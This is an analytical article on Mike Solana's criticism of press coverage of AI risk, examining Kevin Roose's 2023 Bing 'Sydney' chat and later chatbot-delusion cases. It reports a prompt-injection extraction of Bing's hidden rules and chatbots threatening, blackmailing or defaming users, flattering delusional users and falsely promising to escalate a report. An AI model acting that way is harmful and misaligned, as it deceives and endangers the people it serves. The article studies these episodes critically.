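# Mike Solana's criticism of how the press covers AI risk

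## Mike Solana, Pirate Wires and the Bing chatbot story of February 2023

Mike Solana is an American writer and marketing executive who argues that established news outlets exaggerate the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) because frightening stories attract readers. He edits Pirate Wires, a media company he founded, and is chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, a venture capital firm. His longest version of the argument was a February 2023 attack on Kevin Roose's *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), a New York Times column about the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. Over two hours, the chatbot had told Roose that it wanted to be alive and that it was in love with him, and Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards. Solana argued that Roose had wanted a horror story and that the chatbot produced one because he prompted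 it to.

### Solana and his publication

Solana was criticizing the press before he became interested in chatbots. He started Pirate Wires as a one-man newsletter in the summer of 2020. He later told its readers that he had been angry at prominent journalists for treating the disorder he saw in San Francisco as normal and even necessary. Since then he has hired writers and editors, added more newsletters and moved the business from Substack, a newsletter platform in which he is an investor, to its own website.

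Pirate Wires covers technology, politics and culture. In *About us*, Solana lists four regular newsletters: one on the technology business, one on optimistic science, one on San Francisco politics, and the flagship, which carries his own letter. Most of the company's writing is behind a paywall. He defends the paywall by arguing that writing made to catch attention on social networks and earn advertising money "inevitably flattens to a single voice."

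Solana criticises technology journalism while also working for a technology investor, Founders Fund, where Peter Thiel is a partner. He does marketing for the firm and runs its podcast, its annual summit and Hereticon, which it bills as a conference for "thoughtcrime". He has kept both this job and his job at Pirate Wires since the Bing episode, and the hosts of Newcomer's *Silicon Valley's Media War* (2025), a podcast about technology and the press, introduced him by both titles.

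### What the Bing chatbot was

The chatbot ran on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Given some text, an LLM picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The text it learns from, called training data, includes fiction and journalism about AI.

Bing joined such a model to a search engine. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a guide to the product's safeguards, the system passed four things to the model each time a user typed a message:

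- the prompt, meaning the text the user had just entered;
- the recent history of the conversation;
- a hidden set of instructions from Microsoft, called the metaprompt;
- the top results of a web search.

The model composed its reply from all four and from what it had learned in training. Every new message went to the model with the conversation history, including the bot's own earlier replies, so a strange turn early in a chat could affect everything after it. Microsoft also ran separate programs, called classifiers, which checked messages and replies for harmful content and could withhold a reply.

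Outsiders knew little of this in February 2023. At the launch, Microsoft (2023) described the model only as a new OpenAI model that was more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Microsoft later identified it as GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release to the public until March.

### The episode, from launch to reply

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023. It opened the chat feature to a limited group of testers, put everyone else on a waiting list, and promised to extend the preview to millions of people within weeks. The company gave everyday examples of how people might use it, such as planning an anniversary trip, choosing a television, or checking whether a loveseat would fit in the back of a Honda.

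Within days, testers had obtained the metaprompt through prompt injection, which means typing text that gets a model to ignore its instructions. The technology site Ars Technica reported one such attack on 10 February, according to a later timeline by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*). Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, told the bot that he was a developer at OpenAI and asked it to print "the full Sydney document". The bot printed a long list of rules for a chat mode codenamed Sydney, including one that forbade it to disclose that name. An LLM can invent such a document, but several people extracted nearly the same text in different ways, which is good evidence that it was real.

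Microsoft then confirmed the name. Company spokeswoman Caitlin Roulston called Sydney an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that Microsoft began testing in India in late 2020, Windows Central reported in *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. People on social media were claiming that the AI had named itself, and Solana was right to correct them in his reply. The name still stuck to the erratic persona the chatbot showed in long conversations.

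Willison (2023), in *Bing*, gathered several such conversations on 15 February, the day before the Times column appeared. In one, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The bot replied that the film was not out yet because the year was still 2022. When the user's phone showed otherwise, the bot suggested that the phone might have a virus, and it eventually called for an apology. Another user pointed out that the bot could not remember earlier sessions. It responded with paragraphs of sorrow and asked why it had to be Bing Search at all. When von Hagen asked for the bot's honest opinion of him, it searched the web, found his posts about the leaked rules, described him as a potential threat and added that its rules were more important than not harming him.

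Most of these exchanges circulated as screenshots. Solana complained that most of the popular ones were "crudely cut, impossible to corroborate, or both". Willison had the same worry about two of the strangest, but decided they were probably genuine because they resembled what other testers were finding, including Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Later reports support Willison's conclusion. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that the bot compared a technology reporter named O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and notes that NPR's own testers had odd experiences too. Roose's chat was the most famous of these exchanges, but some of the others happened without any talk of dark desires.

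Roose talked to the bot on the evening of Tuesday 14 February, after a Valentine's Day dinner with his wife. He asked about its name and rules, then brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide, and asked the bot to describe its own. The replies included wishes to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose prompted it further, the bot listed destructive acts such as hacking and spreading misinformation. A safety filter deleted the most extreme answers. About an hour in, the bot wrote that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. For much of the second hour, it kept writing that it loved him and that his marriage was unhappy, even after he changed the subject to garden rakes.

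The next day Roose interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Scott did not know why the bot had produced the dark wishes or the declaration of love. He thought the length and range of the chat might have contributed, and said the company might try limiting conversations. On 16 February the Times published Roose's column, which included several caveats about his own part in the chat. It also published the full transcript separately, at about 10,000 words. Fortune (2023) had retold the story by the following day, and by the time Solana wrote about it, Roose's Twitter post on the story had reached 4.2 million impressions.

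Microsoft imposed its limits on 17 February (TweakTown, *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*), allowing users five exchanges per session and fifty per day. In *The new Bing & Edge*, the company said that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and that only about 1% of conversations ran to fifty messages or more. Under the new limit, Roose's chat would have ended when he asked to see the bot's rules, before he first mentioned Jung in his fifteenth message. With the cap, Microsoft treated the strange behaviour as a product fault that comes with long conversations, and two months later the company was still describing the behaviour that way, calling it "conversational drift".

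Solana's reply, "It's a Chat Bot, Kevin", ran in Pirate Wires the week after the column. He went through the transcript almost exchange by exchange, mocking Roose's questions. He accepted that the transcript seemed authentic and complete, which he would not say of the screenshots, but he disputed the meaning that Roose and the Times had given it. He called Roose's column the most notable example of recent "AI hysteria", perhaps of all time.

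### The AI risks Solana accepts

Near the end of that reply, Solana writes that there are legitimate concerns about AI that are important to discuss, and that he has voiced some himself. He names two of his own essays, "Demonic" and "Chaos", both published before the Bing launch.

"Demonic", published in Pirate Wires in September 2022, is about programs that generate images and text. Its title comes from a ghoulish woman's face that a Twitter user had produced with an image generator, in pictures that went viral. Solana himself opens with this spooky AI story, but he immediately tells readers that he does not mean a literal gateway to Hell. Much of the essay is enthusiastic. He imagines training a model on everything he has written and polishing its drafts, so that a piece that once took ten or twelve hours takes one. He also imagines comic-book writers who cannot draw working with models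 trained on great artists.

Solana then asks who loses, and one worry is that artists and writers are paid nothing for the work the models learn from and may not be able to opt out. Engineers often answer that human artists copy each other too. Solana partly accepts this but asks how any art could exist if nobody had ever made something original. He leaves the philosophical question open and considers the question of payment more pressing.

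His larger worry is that culture will stagnate. When a machine can produce adequate work for a thousandth of the price, he argues, talented people stop entering the field. But the machine learned from work that people made when they could still earn a living at it. Output multiplies while the supply of new human work shrinks, and the culture keeps recombining its past. Solana compares the result to *The Matrix*, whose characters live in a simulation stuck in 1999. His argument depends on the premise that such models can mimic but not originate, which he asserts more than he defends. He concedes that the loss would be hard to measure. He ends by praising the engineers and advising "some caution".

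*Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*, which Solana wrote after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, has a wider subject than the Bing piece. He rejects both the robot heaven and the robot hell because the AI of the day was nowhere near advanced enough to bring about either. He expects massive disruption "for no particular reason", because the companies building the technology have no plan for it beyond building it. He also criticises techno-optimists for failing to describe an appealing future in which advanced AI dominates, though a reader of the Bing piece alone might take him for one of them.

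Solana makes the point with two films, *Ex Machina*, in which an AI kills its inventor, and *Her*, in which the AI is kind. He thinks both deal only with whether the machine will be nice or mean, and leave out the wider consequences. The hero of *Her* still has a job writing greeting cards, though machines in his world could write millions of them for almost nothing. Solana expects machines to take over much office, legal and creative work, and to help make judgments that people now make openly, such as what counts as hate speech or what children learn. He calls this "veiled moderation" because a decision delivered by a machine looks impartial but reflects the values of whoever trained the machine. His clearest example is the courts. A model can learn to interpret law only from earlier interpretations, and American judges disagree deeply about how to interpret it, so a person must choose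 which judges the model learns from.

This leads Solana to his own version of the alignment problem. In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and the standard fear is a machine that follows an order so literally that it turns everyone into paperclips. Solana calls AI "a centralizing technology", expensive to build and controlled by very few people. He argues that the alignment that matters is between those people and everyone else. He returned to the theme in early February 2023 in *Sex and Robots*, a weekly news digest. There he defended public scrutiny of OpenAI's staff, arguing that their values would determine how AI thinks and, through it, how other people are permitted to think.

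Solana does not rule out the catastrophe that worries people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He jokes about it and treats it as distant. He writes that robots killing humans are not our future, then adds "(yet)". His dismissal therefore rests on the weakness of early 2023 models and the doomsayers' own admission that the end was some way off, and better models would weaken it. He thought that power in few hands and a stalled culture were already real dangers. He saw no danger in a search tool that "wants to be free", and he objected to the Times directing its readers' attention to it.

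### The three claims

Solana's reply to Roose combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that Sydney's alarming words reflected Roose's prompts and human writing about AI, much of it by journalists, rather than any wishes of the chatbot's own. The second is that Roose and the Times misled readers by framing the chat as a horror story and never explaining how the program produced its answers. The third is that outlets frighten people about AI because fear brings attention and money, which is why Solana ends by congratulating Roose on the clicks.

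## Was the chatbot only repeating its user and its sources?

Five years before the Bing column, Solana (2018), in *Rorschach*, compared people who fear superintelligent machines to a patient looking at an inkblot. The patient sees a murder, or a mother holding her child, in a meaningless stain, and what he sees reveals something about him. Solana thinks something similar happens when people imagine an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than any human. By his "conservative" estimate, the gap in intelligence between the smartest human and such a machine would be 1,000 times the gap between a labradoodle and its owner. He argues that nobody can know what such a mind would want, so people imagine the only mind they know, their own, with greater powers. He concludes that anyone who pictures a monster is probably afraid of "something exactly like you". He allows that many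 people have simply picked up the fear from their neighbours.

The essay offers an explanation for the fear but leaves open whether the fear is justified. The same reasoning would apply to someone who pictures a kind machine. Solana also mentions that a superintelligence might destroy people merely because they are in its way. That scenario doesn't require human malice, so it is hard to read as a reflection of the person imagining it.

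In 2018 the machine was imaginary. By 2023 there was a program that answered back, and Solana could point to a transcript. His argument about it has four steps:

1. An LLM imitates human conversation, whether or not it feels anything.
2. When someone asks it about itself, it builds the answer out of what people have written about AI.
3. It also copies the user's tone and supplies what the user seems to want.
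4. The dark wishes in the transcript therefore came from Roose and from other writers, and are no evidence that the chatbot wished for anything.

Solana wrote in Pirate Wires that "Kevin is making scary faces in a mirror, and talking to himself." Near the end of the piece, he says the bot also reflects its programmers and everyone who writes online. Roose agreed that Sydney was not sentient, and wrote in his column that he knew this. Solana's other two claims, that the bot reflected Roose and that it reflected its programmers and online writers, can be checked against the transcript.

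### Solana's reading of the transcript

Roose explained Jung's idea and asked what the bot's shadow self was like. The bot defined the term, then wrote that it had nothing to repress and was "just a chat mode". Solana stops quoting there and says a robot has humiliated Roose. But in the full transcript, which Roose published, the same reply continues, "But maybe I do have a shadow self." It says this could be the part of it that wants to see images, wishes it could change its rules, or feels stressed. The bot was moving towards the dark persona before Roose pressed it.

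But the missing lines help Solana more than they hurt him. All three suggestions came from earlier in the chat, when Roose had asked what new ability the bot would like, what stressed it, and whether there were any rules it wished it could change. The bot answered no to the question about rules, but eight messages later it suggested that it might have such a wish. Roose then repeated these ideas to the bot, writing that a shadow self would probably want to see images or change its rules, and asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible". The "I want to be free" speech followed and included both wishes. The bot had introduced the speech as "just an experiment" and "not the real me", a disclaimer that Solana could have used but didn't.

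Other parts of the speech, such as wanting to be alive and to escape the chatbox, were not in Roose's messages and more likely came from human writing about AI. Solana's best example is the bot's later claim that its makers were afraid because they had seen other AI systems betray their creators. He points out that this had never happened, though it does in films. The bot also named three colleagues, Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names in computing textbooks, and gave them surnames and a story about a birthday cake made with salt. Solana dismisses this as nonsense, but it is good evidence for his argument because it shows the program filling a gap with familiar material.

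Solana puts more weight on the list of destructive acts. Roose had asked what might "hypothetically" satisfy the shadow self, and the bot's answers included misinformation, fake news and manipulating users into immoral acts. Solana calls these the typical fears of journalists and jokes that Sydney must read the Washington Post. Some of the list does resemble those fears, but it also includes fake coupons, trolling and wiping Bing's servers. Any collection of writing about online abuse would cover most of these acts, so the list cannot be used to show that they came from journalists.

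The clearest case of copying is an exchange about the bot's supposed colleagues, who would not tell it their real names. When the bot asked Roose whether he thought that was fair, he answered in two sentences that it wasn't, and the bot sent them back almost word for word with the pronouns switched. A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft described the same tendency in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The company said that in sessions of 15 or more questions the model could grow repetitive or give answers outside its "designed tone". It suggested two causes, one being that the model at times tried to "reflect in the tone in which it is being asked". Roose's conversation had reached that length when he brought up Jung. Microsoft had an interest in blaming long and provocative chats, but here the transcript supports its account.

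However, the bot copied Roose's wording even when it disagreed with him. When Roose wrote that he had to be honest and that this was pretty weird, the bot wrote that it had to be honest and that this was pretty normal. When he promised that he was not in love with it, the bot promised that he was. It had earlier refused to go on with the shadow self, called him "pushy or manipulative" and asked him to leave it alone. Solana's third step accounts for the phrasing of these replies but not their content, which was the opposite of what Roose was asking for.

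### Search and text generation

Solana's account of how the chatbot works is the weakest part of his argument. When the bot said that rude and manipulative requests caused it stress, he wrote that it was searching previous conversations and collecting web results about what Sydney disliked, which he summarized as "googling itself." Later he describes it as browsing film plots and blog posts.

Bing's chatbot combined a search engine, which finds and returns existing documents, with an LLM, which generates text without looking anything up. An LLM can write a speech for a rebellious robot because it learned the patterns of thousands of stories in training.

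*How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reprints Sydney's leaked instructions. Sydney was to search whenever a user wanted information, up to three times per turn, but for poems, lyrics and similar content it was to use its own words and avoid online sources. In Roose's transcript, Sydney announces a search in only two replies, the one defining Jung's term and the one giving advice about rakes. The Times removed a few annotations containing links, so there may have been other searches. Solana himself hedged with "presumably" when he said the bot had looked up stories about AIs with secret motives.

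Willison explained in an interview at the time that Sydney started each chat afresh, so it could not have searched its previous conversations with other people. The reply about stress has a closer source in Microsoft's hidden instructions. One told Sydney to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people, and when Roose asked for an example of a harmful request, the bot described someone asking for such a joke. Another instruction concerned content that harms someone "physically, emotionally, or financially", and the bot later used nearly the same words to define its safety override. Even when it confessed that it was not really Bing, it listed the qualities Microsoft required ("informative, visual, logical and actionable") and disowned them. These parallels are detailed support for Solana's remark that Sydney mirrored its programmers, and he would have found them if he had compared the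 transcript with the leaked rules.

McGregor gives a more careful version of the mirror argument. He compares the chat to improvised comedy, in which actors accept their partner's premise and build on it. He argues that the hidden rules, the earlier messages and the statistics of human speech online can together explain every reply. The model can break the rules because they are only part of the text that shapes its reply. For example, McGregor told ChatGPT never to use the phrase "two bits", but when he typed "Shave and a haircut...", it completed the jingle with those words.

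"Googling itself" does describe some of the other Bing incidents. Willison said that after Microsoft shortened the sessions, a user could restore what a reset had wiped by asking the bot to look up a news story about its own behaviour. But if search were the main cause of the persona, it should hardly have appeared before the press began writing about Sydney. Willison found a complaint on a Microsoft forum from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, in which a user in India described a rude new Bing chat mode that had told them, "I am perfect and superior." The preview may have run on a different version of the model, but its behaviour cannot have come from press coverage of Sydney, which did not yet exist.

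### The declarations of love

Solana only guesses at why the chatbot declared its love. He wonders whether the declarations were a "fail switch" for users who seem depressed, adds "who knows", and then suggests that the bot was roughly repeating similar conversations between people.

The transcript gives a better explanation of how they started. Roose and the Times were both wrong to write that the declaration came out of nowhere. Roose had asked the bot whether they could be friends and, some messages later, told it "i trust you and i like you!" The next reply was full of affection and ended by offering him a secret. Roose asked for something it had never told anyone. In human writing, a scene like that often ends in a confession of love, so the mirror argument is stronger here than Solana realised.

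That explanation fits the following hour less well. Roose tried to change the subject five times: to the bot's new responsibilities, to anything else, to films, to programming languages and finally to rakes. When he asked about programming languages, the bot wrote a few lines on Python and C++, then several paragraphs on the language of love. A program that gave Roose whatever he wanted would have stopped talking about love.

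The program had only what Roose typed, and he had asked it to stop, so it could not have been responding to the secret wish for the story to continue that Solana implies he had. The more likely cause is the bot's own output, which by this stage it was mirroring more than it was mirroring Roose. The conversation history, which went to the model with every message, held pages of declarations, most of them ending with the same three questions about whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it, so continuing the pattern had become the most likely next step. When Roose's rake request brought in new text from the web, the pattern broke for one long answer, then returned two messages later.

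### What other testers met

Some published chats fit Solana's account closely. Ben Thompson asked the bot how it would respond to someone who had harmed it, and it said that it would not seek revenge. He asked what it would do without rules, and it denied any desire to retaliate. Stratechery records that he then told it to pretend that it was Sydney and that the rules did not apply, and the bot played a villain. In a chat reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a user asked directly whether it had views it wished it could express, and it replied that it was happy being a chat mode and had no hidden agenda.

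The hostile episodes are harder to explain as repetition. The *Avatar* dispute began with an ordinary question about film times. According to *Sydney (Microsoft)*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the bot accused an Associated Press reporter of a 1990s murder, on tenuous or invented evidence, after the agency had reported on Sydney. It also told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Without the full chats, it is impossible to say how far Lazar or the reporter provoked it.

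Solana can still reply that Sydney was reflecting the internet, where people argue like this every day. That is probably true, but the same could be said of any LLM output, because everything an LLM writes derives from its training and the text it is given. The argument is a good reason to doubt that Sydney had wishes, but not to think that Roose caused the behaviour or that other users would not run into it.

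### What later chatbots learned from the story

Roose himself became an example of Solana's second step. In August 2024 he described his reputation among chatbots in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* Many sites had written up the Sydney story, and for months afterwards readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots that seemed hostile when his name came up. When one user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose, it produced a rant of several paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose," according to the extract in Longreads.

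Llama 3 had no connection to Bing or Microsoft and came out more than a year later, so published text is the most plausible link between them. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Roose that internet text a model memorises is "memorialized in the language model". This supports Solana's claim that journalism about frightening AI ends up in what AI writes. But the evidence is anecdotal, and a question about feelings invites an emotional answer. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train the same model with and without such stories.

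If the effect is large, it also makes it less reassuring that the chatbot was only reflecting its user and its sources. Presumably nobody at Meta wanted a model that professed hatred for a named journalist, and the user had not asked for one.

### Chatbot-related delusions

From 2025 the dispute moved to people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. The suspected cause is the chatbot's mirroring of its user. Models tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy, and this may be especially harmful to someone who is losing touch with reality.

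On 29 July 2025, Pirate Wires published "ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis Isn't Real" by its reporter Blake Dodge. Dodge opens by mocking what she presents as a formula, in which a "not-insane person" asks ChatGPT about simulation theory, AI sentience or offerings to the Canaanite god Molech and goes insane, and the press blames OpenAI for failing to protect the vulnerable. She writes that the truth is "just a touch more complicated than that". The blunter subheading says that if you use ChatGPT to plan sacrifices and get a weird answer, "that's on you".

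Solana endorsed the article in his year-end review for Pirate Wires. He said, "Our critique was, um, a lot of these people were already, um, insane". That is a weaker claim than the headline, since some of them may not have been.

Some of the famous cases support him. Tom's Hardware, summarising reporting by the New York Times, describes a man with earlier diagnoses of serious mental illness who took his own life after coming to believe that OpenAI had killed a chatbot persona called Juliet. The Molech example is different, because it seems to come from a story about ChatGPT's safeguards. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Gives Instructions for Dangerous Pagan Rituals and Devil Worship* says that three reporters for The Atlantic confirmed one user's discovery that the program could easily be led into describing rituals of self-mutilation. Those users did ask for a ritual, but the story is not evidence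 about psychosis either way.

The medical literature includes cases of people who were well beforehand. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for personal matters. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians before entering a psychiatric ward. The doctors found no drug use or physical illness. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job. But a first manic episode often comes at about that age, and heavy chatbot use can be an early symptom, so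 a single case cannot show that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT.

A second case report, *You're Not Crazy*, offers more mixed evidence. The patient's psychosis was new, but she had several risk factors. She relapsed after stopping her antipsychotic medication, restarting prescription stimulants and continuing her immersive chatbot use, any of which could have contributed.

The case of Allan Brooks is the hardest for the mirror argument, because ChatGPT reflected his hopes more readily than his doubts. Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He kept asking ChatGPT whether this was real and whether it was just hyping him up. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that it reassured him more than fifty times. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through over a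 million words of the logs and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages to Brooks (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). When Brooks saw through the delusion and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely told him that it would escalate the conversation inside OpenAI.

Models also differ in how they reflect their users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI said the update had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", as quoted in Belshaw's *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"*. Before the withdrawal, one user had shown how easily the model would validate the statement "Today I realized I am a prophet." If the user's beliefs alone determined the answers, changing the model would not have mattered. A September 2025 Pirate Wires article defending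 AI therapists conceded part of this, saying that general chatbots were far more likely to affirm a user than purpose-built ones.

Two later studies looked beyond single patients. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Dupré (2026) describes an analysis that found chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the researchers selected chats from users who were already delusional, the study cannot show how common the problem is. A review of health records at a large medical centre, which Dolan (2026) describes in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, gives a better idea. It linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in only a small fraction of mental health patients. Of those cases, 61% involved people in their first episode of psychosis, and it is unclear whether their illness or their heavy chatbot use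 came first. The other 39% fit Solana's description.

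## Did the New York Times mislead its readers, and how did Kevin Roose answer?

Solana wrote in Pirate Wires that the Times conversation was "dishonest in its framing and execution" and that Roose obviously intended to distort reality. As his main evidence, he says that Roose never explained how Sydney operates or what happens when someone gives it a question, whether in his Twitter thread, in the introduction to the transcript, or in the transcript itself.

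That list leaves out the column. In his reply, Solana calls the transcript "the piece" and never mentions the separate article the Times ran about the same chat, so it is unclear whether he had read it. The omission matters because, although his narrow charge is largely right, he also makes a broader one in his opening paragraph that is wrong. He writes that readers who want to know what these models are and what they can do will struggle to find answers online, "and certainly not from Kevin Roose."

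### The thread and the transcript

In his first Twitter post, which TheBlaze's *'I want to be powerful'* reproduces, Roose called the conversation "disturbing" and wrote that the AI had revealed its real name, described dark and violent fantasies and tried to break up his marriage. According to Solana, the thread also mentioned Roose's trouble sleeping and recommended his podcast. The first post didn't mention that Roose had asked for the fantasies or that the name was already public, but he disclosed both in the column.

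The Times put "I Want to Be Alive" in the transcript's headline and wrote in the summary beneath it that the chatbot "had a desire to be destructive" and loved the columnist. In his introduction to *Bing's A.I. Chat*, Roose said that the technology came from OpenAI and that only a small group of testers could use it. He then wrote that he and Sydney had talked about "its secret desire to be human". He did not explain that a program built to predict words can produce a sentence about a desire without having that desire.

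Roose was writing to the chatbot in the transcript, not to his readers, so it is an odd place to look for an explanation. But the Times could have added one more paragraph above it. Many people who came to those 10,000 words must have known nothing about language models, and the Times did not tell them what they most needed to know.

### What Roose explained in the column

Roose wrote in the column that he had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots and understood reasonably well how they worked. He knew that programmers build them to "predict the next words in a sequence", not to develop runaway personalities, and that chatbots make up facts. Solana's own definition of a language model is only slightly fuller. Roose also said he had rolled his eyes at the credulity of Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired in 2022 after he claimed that one of its models was sentient.

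Before describing the chat, Roose gave his readers several caveats. He said he had pushed the bot "out of its comfort zone" in ways he thought might test its limits. Most people, he wrote, would use Bing for homework or shopping and would not question it about its existence for two hours. He added that Microsoft and OpenAI knew people could misuse the technology and had restricted the first release for that reason. When he came to the list of destructive acts, he told readers not to head for the nearest bunker, because Bing could not do any of these things, "only talk about them."

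In his reply, Solana asks what exactly Roose thinks this thing can do and says a bulleted list would help, though Roose had already answered him.

Near the end of the column, Roose wrote that Sydney was not sentient and offered two guesses about why it had replied as it did. The model might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or his questions about dark fantasies might have made an unhinged reply more likely. These guesses make up most of the mirror argument, and Roose published them the week before Solana did. Roose was less certain than Solana, and added that nobody might ever know exactly why the model responded that way.

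So Roose did explain what Solana accuses him of hiding. The Times also published the whole transcript, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation of dishonesty. Critics needed only the transcript to show how much Roose had steered the conversation, and Solana's reply depends on it.

### Emphasis

A writer can include every necessary caveat and still leave readers with the wrong impression. Solana's complaint is much stronger on this point, even when applied to the column.

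Roose opened by describing himself as "deeply unsettled, even frightened" by the AI's abilities. He compared Sydney to a moody teenager "trapped, against its will, inside a second-rate search engine", though he admitted in the same sentence that this sounded crazy. His readers learned about the fantasies, the declaration of love and the attack on his marriage before they learned that the program predicts words. In the second-to-last paragraph, he said that Sydney is not sentient. He ended by recalling a foreboding that AI "had crossed a threshold" and that the world would never be the same, which he presented as a feeling that lasted a few hours, not as a finding.

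Roose's verbs also make Sydney sound like a person. In the column, Sydney "confessed" things, "wanted" to become human and "fixated" on love. When Roose explains the technology, he tells readers not to take such words literally, but he keeps using them for most of the story.

The technology newsletter Disconnect also criticized Roose in the same week as Solana's column, presenting its criticism as an interview with the chatbot. The interviewer remarked that Roose had spent hours seemingly hoping it would behave erratically, and objected that he called it Sydney and gave it a "split personality". Disconnect is hostile to the technology industry, so a critic need not share Solana's sympathies to make this objection.

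Later accounts also tended to drop the caveats. TheBlaze merged the column and the transcript into a single "10,000-word article". It quoted the bot's speech about wanting to be free and listed the virus and the nuclear codes, but left out Roose's statements that he had pushed the bot, that it could not carry out any of these acts and that it was not sentient. It did keep the line "But maybe I do have a shadow self", which Solana cut. Years later, a writer at Defector remembered Roose as the man who thought Bing had fallen in love with him, though Roose had written the opposite. A hostile writer's memory doesn't show what the average reader took away, but the headline and the first tweet make the mistake easy to understand.

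Roose sometimes left out the caveats. In the column, he wrote that the bot named the virus and the codes when he asked what it would do if it could take any action, however extreme, to satisfy its shadow self. Five days later, in an interview with The Ringer (2023), he summarised this as Sydney "detailing some of its desires to steal nuclear secrets" and release a deadly virus. He had explained earlier in the interview that his questions were about a shadow self, so an attentive listener could work out that Sydney was answering those questions. The Times described The Daily's *Sunday Special* (2023), an episode of its own podcast, as an account of the chatbot's debut and "the creepy things that transpired".

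Roose seems to know how little of an article many people take in. In *Leaving The Times*, which announced his departure from the paper in 2026, he praised podcast listeners for their patience with complex stories and described print readers as "usually skimming and distracted." If that is true, a caveat in the middle of a column influences readers much less than the headline above it, and Solana's criticism of the thread and the introduction is serious.

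Still, this doesn't show that Roose set out to frighten people with an "evil tech industry robot story", as Solana puts it. A week before the column, Roose had warmly praised the new Bing and made it his default search engine. He told The Ringer that he had seen other testers' screenshots and wanted to test the system's boundaries himself, which is normal for a reviewer. He did keep going once the answers became strange, but the column reads more as if he was shaken and described it vividly than as if he was hiding the explanation.

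### A second account in the Times

Ten days after the column, the Times published a reading of the chat very close to Solana's. Ezra Klein, a Times opinion columnist, wrote in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* (2023) that Sydney was a system for predicting text and that Roose had wanted it to get weird. People have written many stories about sinister AI, so the system could predict what a weird answer should sound like. Klein compared the result to an episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong.

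Klein also worried about the people who control the technology, as Solana had in "Chaos". He was less afraid of a chatbot that plays along with a science fiction story than of one that knows a great deal about its users and manipulates them for advertisers. The two men differ politically, and Klein did not accuse Roose of deceiving anyone. But his column makes it difficult to argue that the Times as an institution kept the unexciting explanation from its readers, though some people will have seen only the viral version.

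### How Microsoft and Roose answered

The column included Microsoft's response when it was published. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, called the chat "part of the learning process" and said he was glad it was happening in the open. He added that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab." Speaking generally, he also told Roose that the further a user teases a model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality, an explanation Solana could have quoted with approval.

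Scott had every reason to describe an embarrassing fault as useful research, but his comments are still awkward for Solana, who concludes that "Bing worked." According to Roose's account in The Ringer, he took the transcript to Microsoft before publication and found the company "clearly surprised". Afterwards, the chatbot was much less likely to discuss its feelings, rules or programming. A company does not usually make changes like these to a product that has worked as intended, so Roose was reporting something Microsoft's customers had reason to know.

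Roose seems never to have replied to Solana by name, but he conceded much of the general criticism in a podcast interview with the Next Big Idea Club on 2 March 2023. He had asked AI experts why the bot had been creepy, and he called one kind of answer satisfying: he had asked about its shadow self, so "What did you expect?" It still bothered him that Microsoft could not explain why the program had responded this way.

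In that interview, Roose also gave the plain explanation that was missing from the thread. He said that a language model asked for the top landmarks in Paris predicts the answer from its training data instead of looking at websites. This describes the model without Bing's search function, and Roose wrongly described a model's parameters as text, when they are the numbers that training adjusts. But he explained the difference between searching and generating more accurately than Solana, who had described Sydney as "googling itself."

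Roose did not think the explanation made the incident trivial. According to the description of *Kevin Killed Sydney + Reddit’s C.E.O. Defends Section 230*, the 24 February 2023 episode of his podcast Hard Fork, Bing's AI is not sentient but is "more than glorified autocomplete." He told the Next Big Idea Club, "AI doesn't have to be sentient to be scary."

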